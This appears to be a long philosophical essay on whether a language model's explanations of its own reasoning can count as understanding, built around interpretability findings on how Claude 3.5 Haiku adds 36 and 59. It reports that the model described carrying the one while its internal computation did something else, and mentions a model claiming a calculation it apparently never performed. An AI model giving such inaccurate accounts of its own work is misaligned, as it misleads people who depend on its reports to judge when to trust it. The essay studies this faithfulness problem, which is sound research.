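# Whether a machine's explanations of its own reasoning can amount to understanding

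## The question and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing. After a model answers a question, a person can ask how it arrived at the answer. The reply is a self-explanation, which is a system's account of why it produced an answer or how it reached it. Self-explanations are fluent and sometimes right. Whether they can amount to understanding is a question for epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with knowledge and related achievements. The question is also partly experimental, because researchers can now examine the internal workings of some models and compare a self-explanation with the process it describes.

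### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One such comparison concerns a sum that many people can do in their heads. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, gets from "36+59=" to 95. The researchers found that the model neither relied on an enormous memorised table of sums nor followed the column method that children learn at school. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), mentions both as natural guesses.

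A model of this kind turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers at each stage are the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, describes each list as a shared channel, where each layer reads the current numbers, computes a change and adds it to them. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, while other components transform the information at a single position.

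A single number in these lists seldom has one clear meaning, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second, more readable network to reproduce part of what the first one does. The second network uses some 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers could then draw a graph showing which active features influenced which others and the output.

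For 36+59, the graph had two main parallel routes. One estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. The other route finds the exact last digit. Features for the last digits of the two numbers feed a "lookup table" feature for the pair 6 and 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. (Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits.) The routes combine near the output to give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92.

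In a short chat, the researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. This is the method taught in school, but the graph contained nothing like it. The model might have switched to the school method for the chat, so the researchers also traced the 95 in that conversation back through the network. They found the same set of features as before.

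Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain arithmetic and to do it in separate ways. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating its training text, in which people describe carrying the one. Its ability to do arithmetic developed as training adjusted its internal connections until it produced the right digits. The text contained no description of the two routes for it to imitate.

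The features in the graph do seem to play the part that the researchers assign to them. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also becomes active in an academic citation where the model must predict the year of volume 36 of a journal by adding the volume number to a year tied to the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. Still, the readable network is an imperfect copy of the model. The researchers report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they recover a small part of what goes on. The evidence that the two routes exist is therefore stronger than the evidence that nothing else contributes, and the method could have missed a faint carrying step.

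The case also concerns only one sum and one small model, now two years old. It establishes that a self-explanation can go wrong in this way, but not how often that happens. Claude is not the only model that adds by a method unlike those taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the internals of three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix and appear to add by manipulating the helices for the two numbers, a procedure they call the "Clock" algorithm.

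### Two things an explanation can be about

Haiku's reply explains well why 36 and 59 make 95, but it is a poor explanation of what happened inside the model. Six and nine are fifteen, the ten in the fifteen joins the other tens, and three, five and one are nine. These steps are all correct, and together they show why the sum must be 95. As an account of the model's computation, the part about the ones is half right, because the network did combine a 6 with a 9 and settle on a final 5. But the graph contains a rough estimate instead of a carried 1 and an addition of the tens.

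A self-explanation can thus explain the subject matter (why the answer is correct), the system's own reasoning (how it came to give that answer), or both. Haiku's reply is correct about the subject matter but false about the model's own reasoning. This is easy to miss because "I added the ones" is phrased as a report about the speaker, while most people who read it want help with the sum.

An explanation can also be wrong about its subject matter, such as why a change to a program works. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models propose ways to make computer programs run faster. For a program called jacobi-2d, the recommendation was vectorisation, which lets the processor handle several numbers at once. The stated reason was that this would reduce how often the processor fails to find its data in fast memory. The program did run faster,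 but for some other reason. Its running time cannot establish whether the stated reason also misreports the steps by which the model arrived at its advice.

One can also imagine Haiku truthfully reporting that it estimated the sum at about 92 and determined that the last digit was 5. That report would support the answer if the estimate was within five of the correct sum. It would be less useful to the child, who would learn nothing from it about tens and ones.

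A model's claim about a sum and its claim about how it reached that sum call for different evidence. Anyone who can add can check the first. To check the second, somebody has to look inside the model, or alter its input and see whether the answer changes as the account implies. A model may understand the subject matter even if its reports about itself show no understanding. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a circuit of 28 neurons in another model, Llama-3.1-8B, that does ordinary sums and also works out months, weekdays and hours. The paper argues that as long as this circuit controls the output, one can expect right answers on examples that are new to the model. Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar breadth in Haiku. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active on a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted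 38 to 39 minutes, and the model predicted an end at minute 45. A general ability like this is some evidence that a model understands addition, but not that it understands how it adds.

### Context, chain of thought and faithfulness

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including its own earlier output as well as the user's words. When a user asks Haiku how it got 95, the model's input therefore includes the "95" it wrote. Those characters don't show how the model computed them, but attention layers also pass along information computed at earlier positions. Some trace of the two routes that led to 95 may therefore be available when the model composes its reply, although Haiku does not appear to use it when explaining this sum.

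A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Haiku wrote its account of the sum after it had answered 95, so the account can't have influenced that answer. A chain of thought can influence the answer, because the steps are already in the context window when the model produces it. But the steps may still misdescribe what the model is computing. Anthropic gives two contrasting examples. When a problem needed the square root of 0.64, researchers found features for the intermediate step inside the model. When a problem needed the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of.

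A self-explanation is faithful if it correctly states what produced the answer. This doesn't require the reasoning to be good, since a faithful account of a bad guess would report a bad guess. An explanation can still be sensible, instructive and entirely right about the world when it is unfaithful, as Haiku's was about addition.

### Knowledge, justification and access to one's reasons

The philosophical vocabulary starts with knowledge. To know something, a person has to believe it, and it has to be true. That is not enough, because a lucky guess is also a true belief. Long's *Epistemic Justification* traces the problem to Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates asks what turns true belief into knowledge. Philosophers usually call this further requirement justification. On most views, it consists of evidence or good reasons, or of having formed the belief in a proper way.

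In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. In a simple example of this kind, a woman glances at a station clock that has kept good time for years, sees that it shows ten past four, and believes that it is ten past four. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, yet most philosophers deny that she knows the time, because her reason led her to the truth by accident. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases. They matter here because a machine's correct explanation of its own reasoning may also be correct by accident.

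A second dispute concerns what justification depends on. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* defines internalism as the view that a person must be aware, or able to become aware, of the basis for a justified belief, such as evidence or experience. The newer version cites Laurence BonJour for a demanding form of this view, on which nobody knows anything without sufficiently good reasons "available to reflection". Externalists reject the requirement. The best-known externalist theory, reliabilism, counts a belief as justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer has no idea what that process is.

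Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, credits externalism with a plausible explanation of why justified beliefs are likely to be true. But externalism loses sight of the believer's own perspective, which internalism takes into account. If a demon gave someone false experiences that felt exactly like ordinary ones, many people would judge the victim's beliefs to be as well justified as anyone's, since the victim would have the same things to go on. Externalists have had trouble explaining that judgement, because the process that produces the victim's beliefs almost always produces false ones.

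"Internalism" is also ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters for machines. *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism* takes up a distinction that Richard Feldman and Earl Conee drew in 2001. Mentalism is the view that justification depends on factors within the thinker, while accessibilism is the view that the thinker must have access to the justification. A model's activations are within it. If they can count as mental states at all, a mentalist could accept them as grounds for an answer even though the model has no way to call them up and consider them, but an accessibilist could not. The rest of this report uses the accessibilist notion, in which reflectively accessible grounds are reasons for a belief that the believer can bring to mind by reflection alone.

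The addition case shows how these theories differ. A reliabilist who is willing to speak of a machine's beliefs can count Haiku's answer of 95 as justified if its two routes dependably yield correct sums, with or without an explanation. The reply about carrying the one came from imitating human explanations of arithmetic, which are mostly sound, so the reliabilist may also accept it as an account of arithmetic. It fails as an account of the model's own reasoning, because imitating human writing would presumably have produced the same reply whatever the circuits were doing. An accessibilist would also ask whether the model could produce and weigh any reasons for what it wrote.

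### The argument

From these materials one can build an argument against treating self-explanations as understanding.

1. Understanding requires reflectively accessible grounds.
2. Language models produce their self-explanations without reflectively accessible grounds.

Therefore the self-explanations of language models are not understanding, and where they are correct they are correct by luck.

If both premises are true, the system lacks understanding. It does not follow as directly that a correct account is correct by luck. A reliable process may have produced the account even if the system has no access to that process. The account's correctness would then be luck only from the system's perspective, and someone who knew the process would have expected it. The stronger claim, that the account could easily have been false, requires evidence about how the system produced it.

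The argument also means different things for the two objects. If the object is the model's own reasoning, the grounds would have to include some access to the process that produced the answer, and Haiku's reply is a clear example of an account given without that access. The grounds for understanding the subject matter are facts about tens and ones. The model can state those facts in the context window and then apply them to another sum, so it is much less obvious that they are unavailable to it, though restating reasons in text may not be what philosophers mean by reflection.

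Premise 1 is appealing because people ordinarily treat the ability to say why something works as a sign of understanding, which is also Chacón Sartori's starting point. BonJour's requirement concerns knowledge, however, and a defender has to show that it also applies to understanding. The objection to the premise is that it may exclude too many people. A master craftsman can know where to strike the chisel without being able to say why. And on a theory of Peter Carruthers's, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies to machines, people learn what they themselves believe and intend by interpreting their own behaviour, much as they interpret other people's.

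One argument for premise 2 starts from how models run. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) points out that when a user asks a model to explain an output, the model simply runs again on a longer text. A true explanation of the mechanism would have to refer to things like the activations or training data behind the output, and if the new run has no access to that information, its explanation cannot reflect it. Some of this information may be available, however, because attention can carry earlier results forward. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) grants that the explanations models give on request may bear no relation to the computation, but treats this as a fault that further training might repair. The objection to premise 2 is that models may have privileged access, meaning a route to facts about themselves that an outside observer with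 the same inputs and outputs lacks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. Barez and colleagues, who review several such results alongside several failures, judge that this access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

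## What understanding requires

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a family who come home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why it happened, and the chief tells him that the cause was faulty wiring. The boy believes this, having heard it from a reliable source in words he could follow, but he may have no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why his house burned down but does not understand why.

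Alison Hills makes a similar point about moral reasons. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering that modern farming causes, and that someone learns both that it is wrong and why from an authority she rightly trusts. If a friend then asks her about eating fish, or animals reared in better conditions, she may not know what to say.

A language model could be in the same position when it explains a sum. Its training text contains many statements that a ten "carries over", and a model that repeats one of them shows no more understanding than the boy does when he repeats the chief's words to his friends. But philosophers disagree about what the boy lacks, so a machine would have to do different things to satisfy each of them.

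### Seeing what depends on what

On a view that goes back at least to Aristotle, to understand why something happened is to know its cause. A boy who is told that his house burned down because of faulty wiring looks like a counterexample, since he seems to know the cause without understanding the fire. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, defends the view by distinguishing two ways of knowing a cause. A person can only accept the sentence "the house burned down because of faulty wiring" on good authority, or he can grasp how the fire depended on the wiring. If he grasps this, he can see that with sound wiring, other things being equal, the house would still be standing, and he has at least some understanding of the fire.

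Grasping is the mental relation to an explanation that is supposed to turn having it into understanding it. The word is a metaphor, which Grimm explains with an example. Someone uses a calculator to add 207 and 86 and trusts its answer, 293. She now knows a truth that could not have been otherwise, but only because she trusts the calculator. Telling her that the answer is *necessarily* 293 doesn't help, since she can take that on trust too. She has to see for herself that 207 and 86 could not add up to anything else. Grimm thinks that people grasp causes in a parallel way, by seeing how a change in one thing would or would not change another. Someone who sees this can typically answer what the philosopher James Woodward calls "what if things had been different" questions.

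Understanding comes in degrees, since people can answer more or fewer of these questions. The boy understands a little if he sees that sound wiring would have prevented the fire, and the chief, who knows what about the wiring started it, understands much more. Grimm compares a cook who knows that chopping onions makes his eyes water with a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible and can therefore predict what would happen with other vegetables. If we denied that the cook understood anything, a physicist could say the same of the chemist by the same reasoning, and little of what we ordinarily call understanding would count.

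Grimm also suspects that a boy may not be able to believe the explanation without seeing some of the dependence. If he doesn't see that "because" implies that the wiring made a difference, he may be repeating words like a parrot, or believing only that whatever the chief said is true. The same doubt applies to a model that can produce the sentence about carrying but do nothing else with it. Such a model would lack even the knowledge that Pritchard grants the boy.

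Grimm's *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* describes understanding as grasping what the difference between two alternatives depends on. To understand why 36 and 59 make 95, a system would have to see that the sum is 95 rather than 85 because six and nine make more than ten. Digits do not cause a sum in the way that wiring causes a fire, but Grimm also counts other kinds of dependence, including the dependence of a whole on its parts.

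Testing for this is harder than one might expect. Asking "What if the second number had been 52?" only poses another sum, which a pocket calculator can answer. A better question changes something people usually take for granted when adding, such as counting in tens. In a notation that counts in twelves, six and nine make one twelve with three left over, so the 1 is still carried and "36 + 59" comes to "93". A system that can work this out has some idea of what the carried 1 is for.

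To understand its own reasoning, a system would have to see what its answer depended on inside the network. Suppose researchers replaced Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 with its feature for 1 and 2, so that the last digit became 3, and left the estimate of about 92 unchanged. If Haiku worked by carrying, it would no longer have a ten to carry and would answer 83. If the graph is right, it would answer 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to the estimate. On Grimm's account, Haiku understands how it got 95 only if it can see that 93 is the answer to expect. Someone relying on its reply about carrying the one would expect 83.

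### Working with an explanation

In "Understanding Why" (2016), Hills describes grasping as a set of abilities. On her account, a person who grasps the relation between a fact and its reason has that relation under her control. She can follow someone else's explanation of the fact and give one in her own words. She can infer the fact from the reason, and supply the reason when she learns the fact. She can also do both in similar cases, which the person who took her views about meat on trust cannot do.

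A chat model seems to have these abilities when the subject is simple addition. It can restate an explanation of carrying, then explain why 47 and 38 make 85 and why adding 41 and 38 to get 79 requires no carrying. When the subject is the model's own reasoning, the similar cases are other tasks that use the same parts of the network. Haiku used the same feature for 6 and 9 to add 36 and 59 and to predict the year of a journal volume. A system that had the abilities Hills describes, applied to its own reasoning, would recognise that it had done much the same thing in both tasks. Nothing in the reply about carrying suggests that Haiku could do this.

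Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa put more weight on the explanation than on the abilities. For Strevens, understanding is grasping a correct explanation, one that gives only the causes that made a difference. An explanation of the fire would mention the wiring but not the colour of the curtains. In more recent work, he describes grasping a property as being highly proficient at tasks related to it. A system that understood its own addition in this sense would cite the estimate and the last-digit lookup, omit the many active features that made no difference, and be good at recognising estimates and lookups when they occurred.

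Khalifa also denies that understanding tolerates luck better than knowledge does, and he doubts that it requires any abilities beyond those involved in knowing a correct explanation. On his account, anyone who believes a roughly correct explanation has minimal understanding, including the boy. Someone understands better if she grasps more of the relevant explanations and the connections between them, or if her grasp is more like scientific knowledge. Scientists get such knowledge by comparing plausible rival explanations against the evidence.

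The main alternative to the true explanation of Haiku's reasoning is that it used the method taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues could check this against the graph. To go beyond a minimal understanding of itself, Haiku would have to find evidence, in whatever traces of the computation were still available to it, that it had not used this far more familiar method.

The difference between the boy's state and the chief's also has a formal treatment. Let t : φ mean that t explains φ, and let Kᵢ mean that agent i knows what follows. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds on earlier work in which agent i understands why φ when

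∃t₁ ∃t₂ Kᵢ(t₂ : (t₁ : φ)).

In words, there is an explanation of φ and a further explanation of why the first explains φ, and the agent knows this. If φ is that the house burned down, t₁ is the faulty wiring and t₂ might be that a damaged wire can overheat and set fire to the wood around it. The boy has t₁ but not t₂. Wei's newer system replaces this single standard with numbered levels. Level 1 is minimal understanding, level 2 is everyday understanding, some higher level is typical of scientists, and ideal understanding satisfies every finite level.

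Wei treats an agent's understanding of her own knowledge separately. When we ask why Ann knows that the Earth orbits the Sun, we normally want her reasons for believing it, not an explanation of gravity. A special rule therefore moves an agent from level 1 to level 2 when the question is why she herself knows something, because she can reflect on her reason as her reason. The rule goes no higher than level 2 and does not cover what other people know. It is plausible for people, but applying it to a machine assumes much of what is in doubt, which is whether the system has a reason for its answer and can recognise it as the reason it had.

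### Representations and theories

Daniel Wilkenfeld's earlier account says that to understand something, a person needs a mental representation of it that she can modify in small ways to produce new representations that help her draw useful inferences. She doesn't need an explanation. In later work he describes understanding as compression, which means that the person has a compact representation and can unpack it when she needs to. For example, a child who knows the hundred single-digit sums and the rule for carrying can work out all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers.

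Haiku's method is also compact, since it combines single-digit sums with a rough estimate. A model can therefore meet Wilkenfeld's conditions relatively easily when the subject is addition, even if its output never mentions carrying. The conditions are much harder to meet when the subject is the model's own reasoning. Haiku would need a representation of the two routes, as well as the routes themselves, and would have to be able to vary that representation, for example by working out what would follow from a worse estimate.

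The philosopher of science Henk de Regt gives a two-part account of understanding, which *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) quotes in full. Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that draws on an intelligible theory and is both empirically adequate and internally consistent. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations", though this condition is sufficient for intelligibility, not necessary. According to *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), de Regt also holds that data visualisation can contribute to understanding apart from any explanation it provides.

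A person who finds arithmetic intelligible can tell at a glance that the sum of 36 and 59 must be odd and less than 100. Haiku's estimating route does something similar, but estimating on the way to an answer is not yet recognizing what arithmetic implies. To understand its own reasoning, Haiku would need a theory of how it adds, and it would need to be able to use that theory as easily as that person uses arithmetic. It could then recognize, for example, that a bad enough estimate would make the answer wrong by ten but leave the last digit right.

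### Whether the explanation has to be true

Knowledge is factive: nobody can know something false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports that most philosophers think understanding why something is so is factive too. If the family blames an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring, they do not understand why their house burned down, even if their explanation is coherent. By this standard, Haiku does not understand how it got 95, because the explanation it gave is false.

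It is less clear whether truth is required for what philosophers call objectual understanding, the understanding of a whole subject such as evolution or the motion of the planets. Catherine Elgin argues that this kind of understanding can survive falsehoods even among a person's central beliefs. A seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes is strictly wrong, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. But she still has some grasp of evolution, and a better one than a child who thinks that humans never evolved. Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun in a circle was also false, but it advanced understanding. Kepler's theory that the orbit is an ellipse was a further advance, and astronomers have since revised that too. Elgin argues that if understanding required truth, we would have to deny that much of science provides understanding.

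Pritchard replies that a scientist can use a false claim without believing it. Chemists who calculate with the ideal gas law know that no gas obeys it exactly, so they need not believe anything false. This reply works for the gas law but less well for Elgin's other cases, since Copernicus and the child both believed what they said. The Encyclopedia argues against Elgin that people take back claims to understanding, as when a student who gets a bad grade says she only thought she understood the subject. This practice suggests that truth matters, though it doesn't show how much falsehood understanding allows.

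Elgin's view applies naturally to explanations of neural networks, which are nearly always simplified. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be a copy of the model. He concludes that simplified stand-ins for a network need only be "true enough". He also claims that nobody can verify which parameters a deep network is using, which seems too strong when a model's developers have its weights. Rudin's point holds even for those developers, since no self-explanation of a few sentences could describe everything that happened when Haiku added two numbers.

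A description can leave things out without stating anything false, however. "I estimated the sum and found the last digit separately" omits nearly all the detail but fits the graph, while "I carried the 1" does not fit it. The carrying explanation might still be true enough for some purposes, as Copernicus's circles were. It works well for predicting Haiku's answers to ordinary sums whenever Haiku adds correctly. But when the question is what would happen if part of the network changed, it gives 83 where the graph gives 93. People who ask a model how it reached an answer often want to know when to trust it, and the carrying explanation is a poor guide to that.

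### Where the accounts disagree

Apart from Elgin's possible leniency, the accounts agree about Haiku's actual reply. They disagree about the boy and two other cases. The first is a silent adder, a system that adds correctly and copes with changes such as counting in twelves but cannot say why its answers are right. The second is a bare report, in which a model truthfully states that it combined an estimate with a last digit but can do nothing further with this information. None of these philosophers wrote about Haiku or the silent adder, so the verdicts below are inferences from their conditions for understanding.

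| Account | The boy, on why the house burned down | The silent adder, on why 36 + 59 = 95 | The bare report, on how the model got 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm | A little, if he sees that sound wiring would have prevented the fire | Some, since it can follow how the sum depends on the digits | Very little, until the model can tell how a change in either route would affect the answer |
| Hills | No, because he cannot handle similar cases | No, because it cannot explain the sum | No, because it cannot handle similar cases |
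| Strevens | No, unless he is proficient with the idea of faulty wiring | No, because it has no explanation to grasp | No, unless the model can recognise estimates and lookups |
| Khalifa | Yes, minimally | No, because it believes no explanation | Yes, minimally, if the model has beliefs |
| Wilkenfeld | No, because he has no representation he can usefully vary | Yes, if its representation of numbers supports new inferences | No, for the same reason as the boy |
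| De Regt | No, because he has no theory of electricity that he can use | No, because it has no explanation | No, because it has no usable theory of its own workings |
| Elgin | No, because one isolated claim is too little | Perhaps in part, because it uses what it has learned | No, though the roughness of the report would not count against it |

The first premise of the argument that self-explanations cannot be understanding was that understanding requires reflectively accessible grounds. None of the seven accounts lists this as a condition. Hills comes nearest, because a person who can explain a fact in her own words can presumably bring the reason to mind. For Grimm and Wilkenfeld, what matters is whether the system can follow the dependence or vary the representation, and the silent adder might do either without being able to reflect. Some philosophers want understanding to be transparent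 to the person who has it, but Hubert and Malfatti (2023) argue in *Towards Ideal Understanding* that neither transparency nor grasping is a reasonable condition even for ideal understanding. A defender of the premise therefore needs an argument for it beyond the general idea that understanding is more demanding than knowledge.

### Testing a machine for understanding

If understanding is a set of abilities, we should be able to test for it. Barman, de Regt and colleagues propose a way to do this for scientific understanding. They point out that teachers judge whether students understand by setting exams, without inspecting their brains, and they see no reason why a mechanism unlike the human one could not produce understanding. In their view, an agent understands a phenomenon to the degree that it has a sufficiently complete representation of it, can generate consistent and empirically adequate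 explanations, and can draw a broad range of correct inferences about what would happen in other circumstances.

Barman and colleagues would measure these with three kinds of question. What-questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions ask for explanations, such as why charge is conserved. W-questions ask what would be different if something changed, such as how a weight on a spring would behave if the spring were stiffer or, less predictably, if it broke. Experts in each field would write the questions and keep the answers off the internet so that a system could not look them up. A reviewer objected that w-questions alone would be enough. Barman and colleagues answered that such a test would give no credit to an agent that can explain things but cannot yet reason about alternatives. They proposed the test but did not try it on any models.

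Such an exam would be easy to write for addition. For a model's own reasoning, the examiner must first find the right answers by tracing the computation, which works for only some prompts. The examiner could instead ask the model what it would have answered to a different prompt, then try that prompt. But if asked what it would have answered to 36 + 52, a model could pass by working out the sum, without understanding how it adds.

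*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), by Mario Krenn and colleagues, applies an earlier version of de Regt's theory. In its test, a teacher, who may be a machine, explains a scientific theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions both. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher could fail because of a bad student, and that a teacher and student who are equally wrong could pass. They suggest testing the student before and after the lesson and testing the teacher separately. With those changes, Haiku could pass when teaching addition but fail when teaching how it adds.

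In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observations and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who thinks that performance on the test constitutes understanding will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who thinks the score is only evidence of what is inside the program may prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. Someone who holds an ability account can also prefer EQUATION if the test includes times missing from the table, because LOOK-UP cannot answer those items.

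A system can also score well with a bad internal model. Chen and colleagues mention a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although the map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. This is a reason to look inside a system even if one believes understanding is an ability, since nobody can test every case.

Chen and colleagues also discuss requirements about causal history, which could be added to any of these accounts. They imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Interactions with another patient, Alex B., would have left the system in the same state, but it has never met her. If we want to say that the system understands Alex and not Alex B., the difference must lie in its history. A similar requirement seems reasonable for self-explanations. Haiku's words about carrying came from people's descriptions of how people add. A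 model that really did carry the one, but said so only because people say so, would explain its reasoning accurately and could do well on the exam. Yet its explanation would have no more to do with its own computation than Haiku's did.

### Stuart's argument that AI cannot have understanding

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that behavioural tests of this kind leave out something essential. He focuses on pragmatic understanding, the kind a pianist has of a piano, and distinguishes abilities from skills. Seeing what is in front of you is an ability, whereas spotting a tumour in an X-ray is a skill, because a radiologist learned it through deliberate practice and has some control over how she uses it. On Stuart's account, an agent has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if it has the skills to manipulate the system robustly and successfully for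 its own goals, and is responsible and deserves praise for having gained them. He also offers an internalist version, in which the agent must correctly recognise that it has the skills, but he does not choose between the two.

To be responsible, an agent has to be aware of the consequences of its actions and have control over them. Stuart thinks current AI meets neither condition. Algorithms are rules for manipulating symbols, and rules are not agents. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, isn't aware of what a protein is. Control requires acting on purposes or reasons, which are mental states about the world. Stuart thinks AI will lack these at least until its symbols have some connection to real things. He concludes that AI has no pragmatic understanding. He argues that it also lacks explanatory and objectual understanding, because both require grasp, which is itself a skill,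 at least in science. But AI can increase the understanding of the people who use it. A laboratory that works with AlphaFold gains pragmatic understanding of protein folding by combining the program's abilities with the skills of its scientists.

The premise that understanding must deserve praise is the easiest to doubt. Stuart considers the objection that understanding a stop sign takes almost no effort. He allows that this may be a "deviant" kind of pragmatic understanding that deserves no praise, and says it is unlikely to interest philosophers of science. But understanding 36 + 59 is the same kind of case. An adult who understands why the answer is 95 deserves no praise for it by scientific standards, so deserving praise cannot be what separates the adult from Haiku. Stuart would say that the adult still has a skill, which she learned on purpose.

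This history may not matter, though. Imagine a woman who wakes from an operation able to read X-rays as well as any radiologist, to explain her judgements and to decide when to make them. She did nothing to earn these abilities. On Stuart's definition she has no pragmatic understanding of X-rays, but it seems more natural to say that she understands them and deserves no credit for it. Stuart worries that without the responsibility requirement we would have to credit calculators and telescopes with epistemic achievements, because their abilities far exceed ours. But Hills's conditions already exclude them, since a telescope cannot explain anything or deal with a similar case.

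His premises about awareness and control are harder to assess, because he does not argue for them at length. He accepts what he calls the majority view in the philosophy of AI, that current systems cannot bear responsibility. Some of the works he cites for this, such as Robert Sparrow's from 2007, are about who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills someone. That is a demanding sort of responsibility, and we credit small children with understanding sums long before we would hold them responsible for a crime. Stuart could reply that responsibility comes in degrees and that a child has some awareness of what she is doing. His argument would then depend mostly on awareness, and "rules are not agents" doesn't settle whether a machine has it. Haiku is a trained network running on a computer, and it differs from the rules that describe it just as a brain differs from the laws of chemistry.

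The step from pragmatic to explanatory understanding also has a gap. Stuart calls grasp a skill because nobody is born with concepts such as enthalpy. This shows that people have to learn them, but not that the learning must be deliberate. Haiku learned to add during training, and Stuart would need a further reason to deny that what it learned can support a grasp of addition.

His point about symbols may hold for AlphaFold, but it is more open to dispute for language models. Chen and colleagues describe the view that a model's words can refer to strawberries because people who had contact with strawberries wrote its training text. They also describe the objection that reference requires senses or an intention to communicate. Numbers are a different case, since nobody has sensory contact with 95. When a model explains its own reasoning, it has to describe something inside itself. An estimate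 made in the network could affect what the model later writes about that estimate, regardless of how its symbols connect to the outside world. Haiku's reply shows no sign of this, but that is a finding about one reply and does not follow from Haiku being an algorithm.

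## Explanations that are true by luck

If the argument against self-explanations is sound, a machine that explains itself correctly does so only by luck. Assessing this requires knowing what luck is and whether anyone can understand something by luck. Philosophers disagree far more about the second question than the first.

### What makes a true belief lucky

On Duncan Pritchard's modal account of luck, an event is lucky if it happens but could easily have failed to happen, given the same relevant starting conditions. Someone who wins a fair lottery is lucky because she could easily have lost. She would not have been lucky if she had rigged the draw, and nobody is lucky that the sun rose this morning. Philosophers express what could easily have happened in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A world is nearby if little would have to change to make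 it the actual one. A lucky event therefore happens in the actual world but fails to happen in at least one nearby world with the same relevant starting conditions.

The modal account of luck has rivals. Some philosophers define luck as a lack of control, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* notes. Steglich-Petersen (2010), in *Luck as an epistemic notion*, argues that an event is lucky for someone only if she was not in a position to know that it would happen. The modal account has an advantage when the subject is a machine, because one can partly test for luck from outside by changing the conditions slightly and seeing what the same process produces.

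Veritic luck is luck that a belief is true, given the method that produced it. More exactly:

*A belief that p is veritically lucky if and only if p is true, but the method that produced the belief produces a false belief in some nearby world.*

Mylan Engel, who introduced the notion in 1992, held the believer's evidence fixed instead of her method. Suppose a woman has excellent evidence that her husband is faithful but ignores it, and believes he is faithful only because she could not bear the alternative. Her evidence makes it unlikely that she is wrong, but her method would have led her to the same belief about an unfaithful husband. Similarly, Haiku may have had some trace of its two routes available but not used it.

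The false belief in the nearby world can be a different belief from the one the person actually formed. The sum of 36 and 59 is 95 in every possible world, so nobody could believe this and be wrong. But someone who chooses 95 by sticking a pin into a list of numbers is right by luck, because the pin could easily have landed on 94. If the definition covered only the belief the person actually formed, no correct belief about arithmetic could be lucky.

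Philosophers also differ on how many nearby worlds must contain an error for a true belief to count as lucky. Mark Heller holds that one is enough, if it is among the worlds that the context picks out. In a 2005 book, Pritchard required the belief to be false in most of the nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. The choice matters for a system that is usually right. Suppose a model gives a false explanation once in every fifty times it is asked the same question. Its correct explanations are lucky if one error is enough, but not if most of the nearby worlds must contain one.

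### Intervening and environmental luck

The woman who reads the right time from a stopped clock is right through intervening luck. Something goes wrong between the fact and her belief, and a second accident makes the belief true anyway. In *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, Khalifa (2013) retells an example from Roderick Chisholm that has the same structure. A shepherd sees a shaggy dog, takes it for a sheep and believes there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is standing behind the dog.

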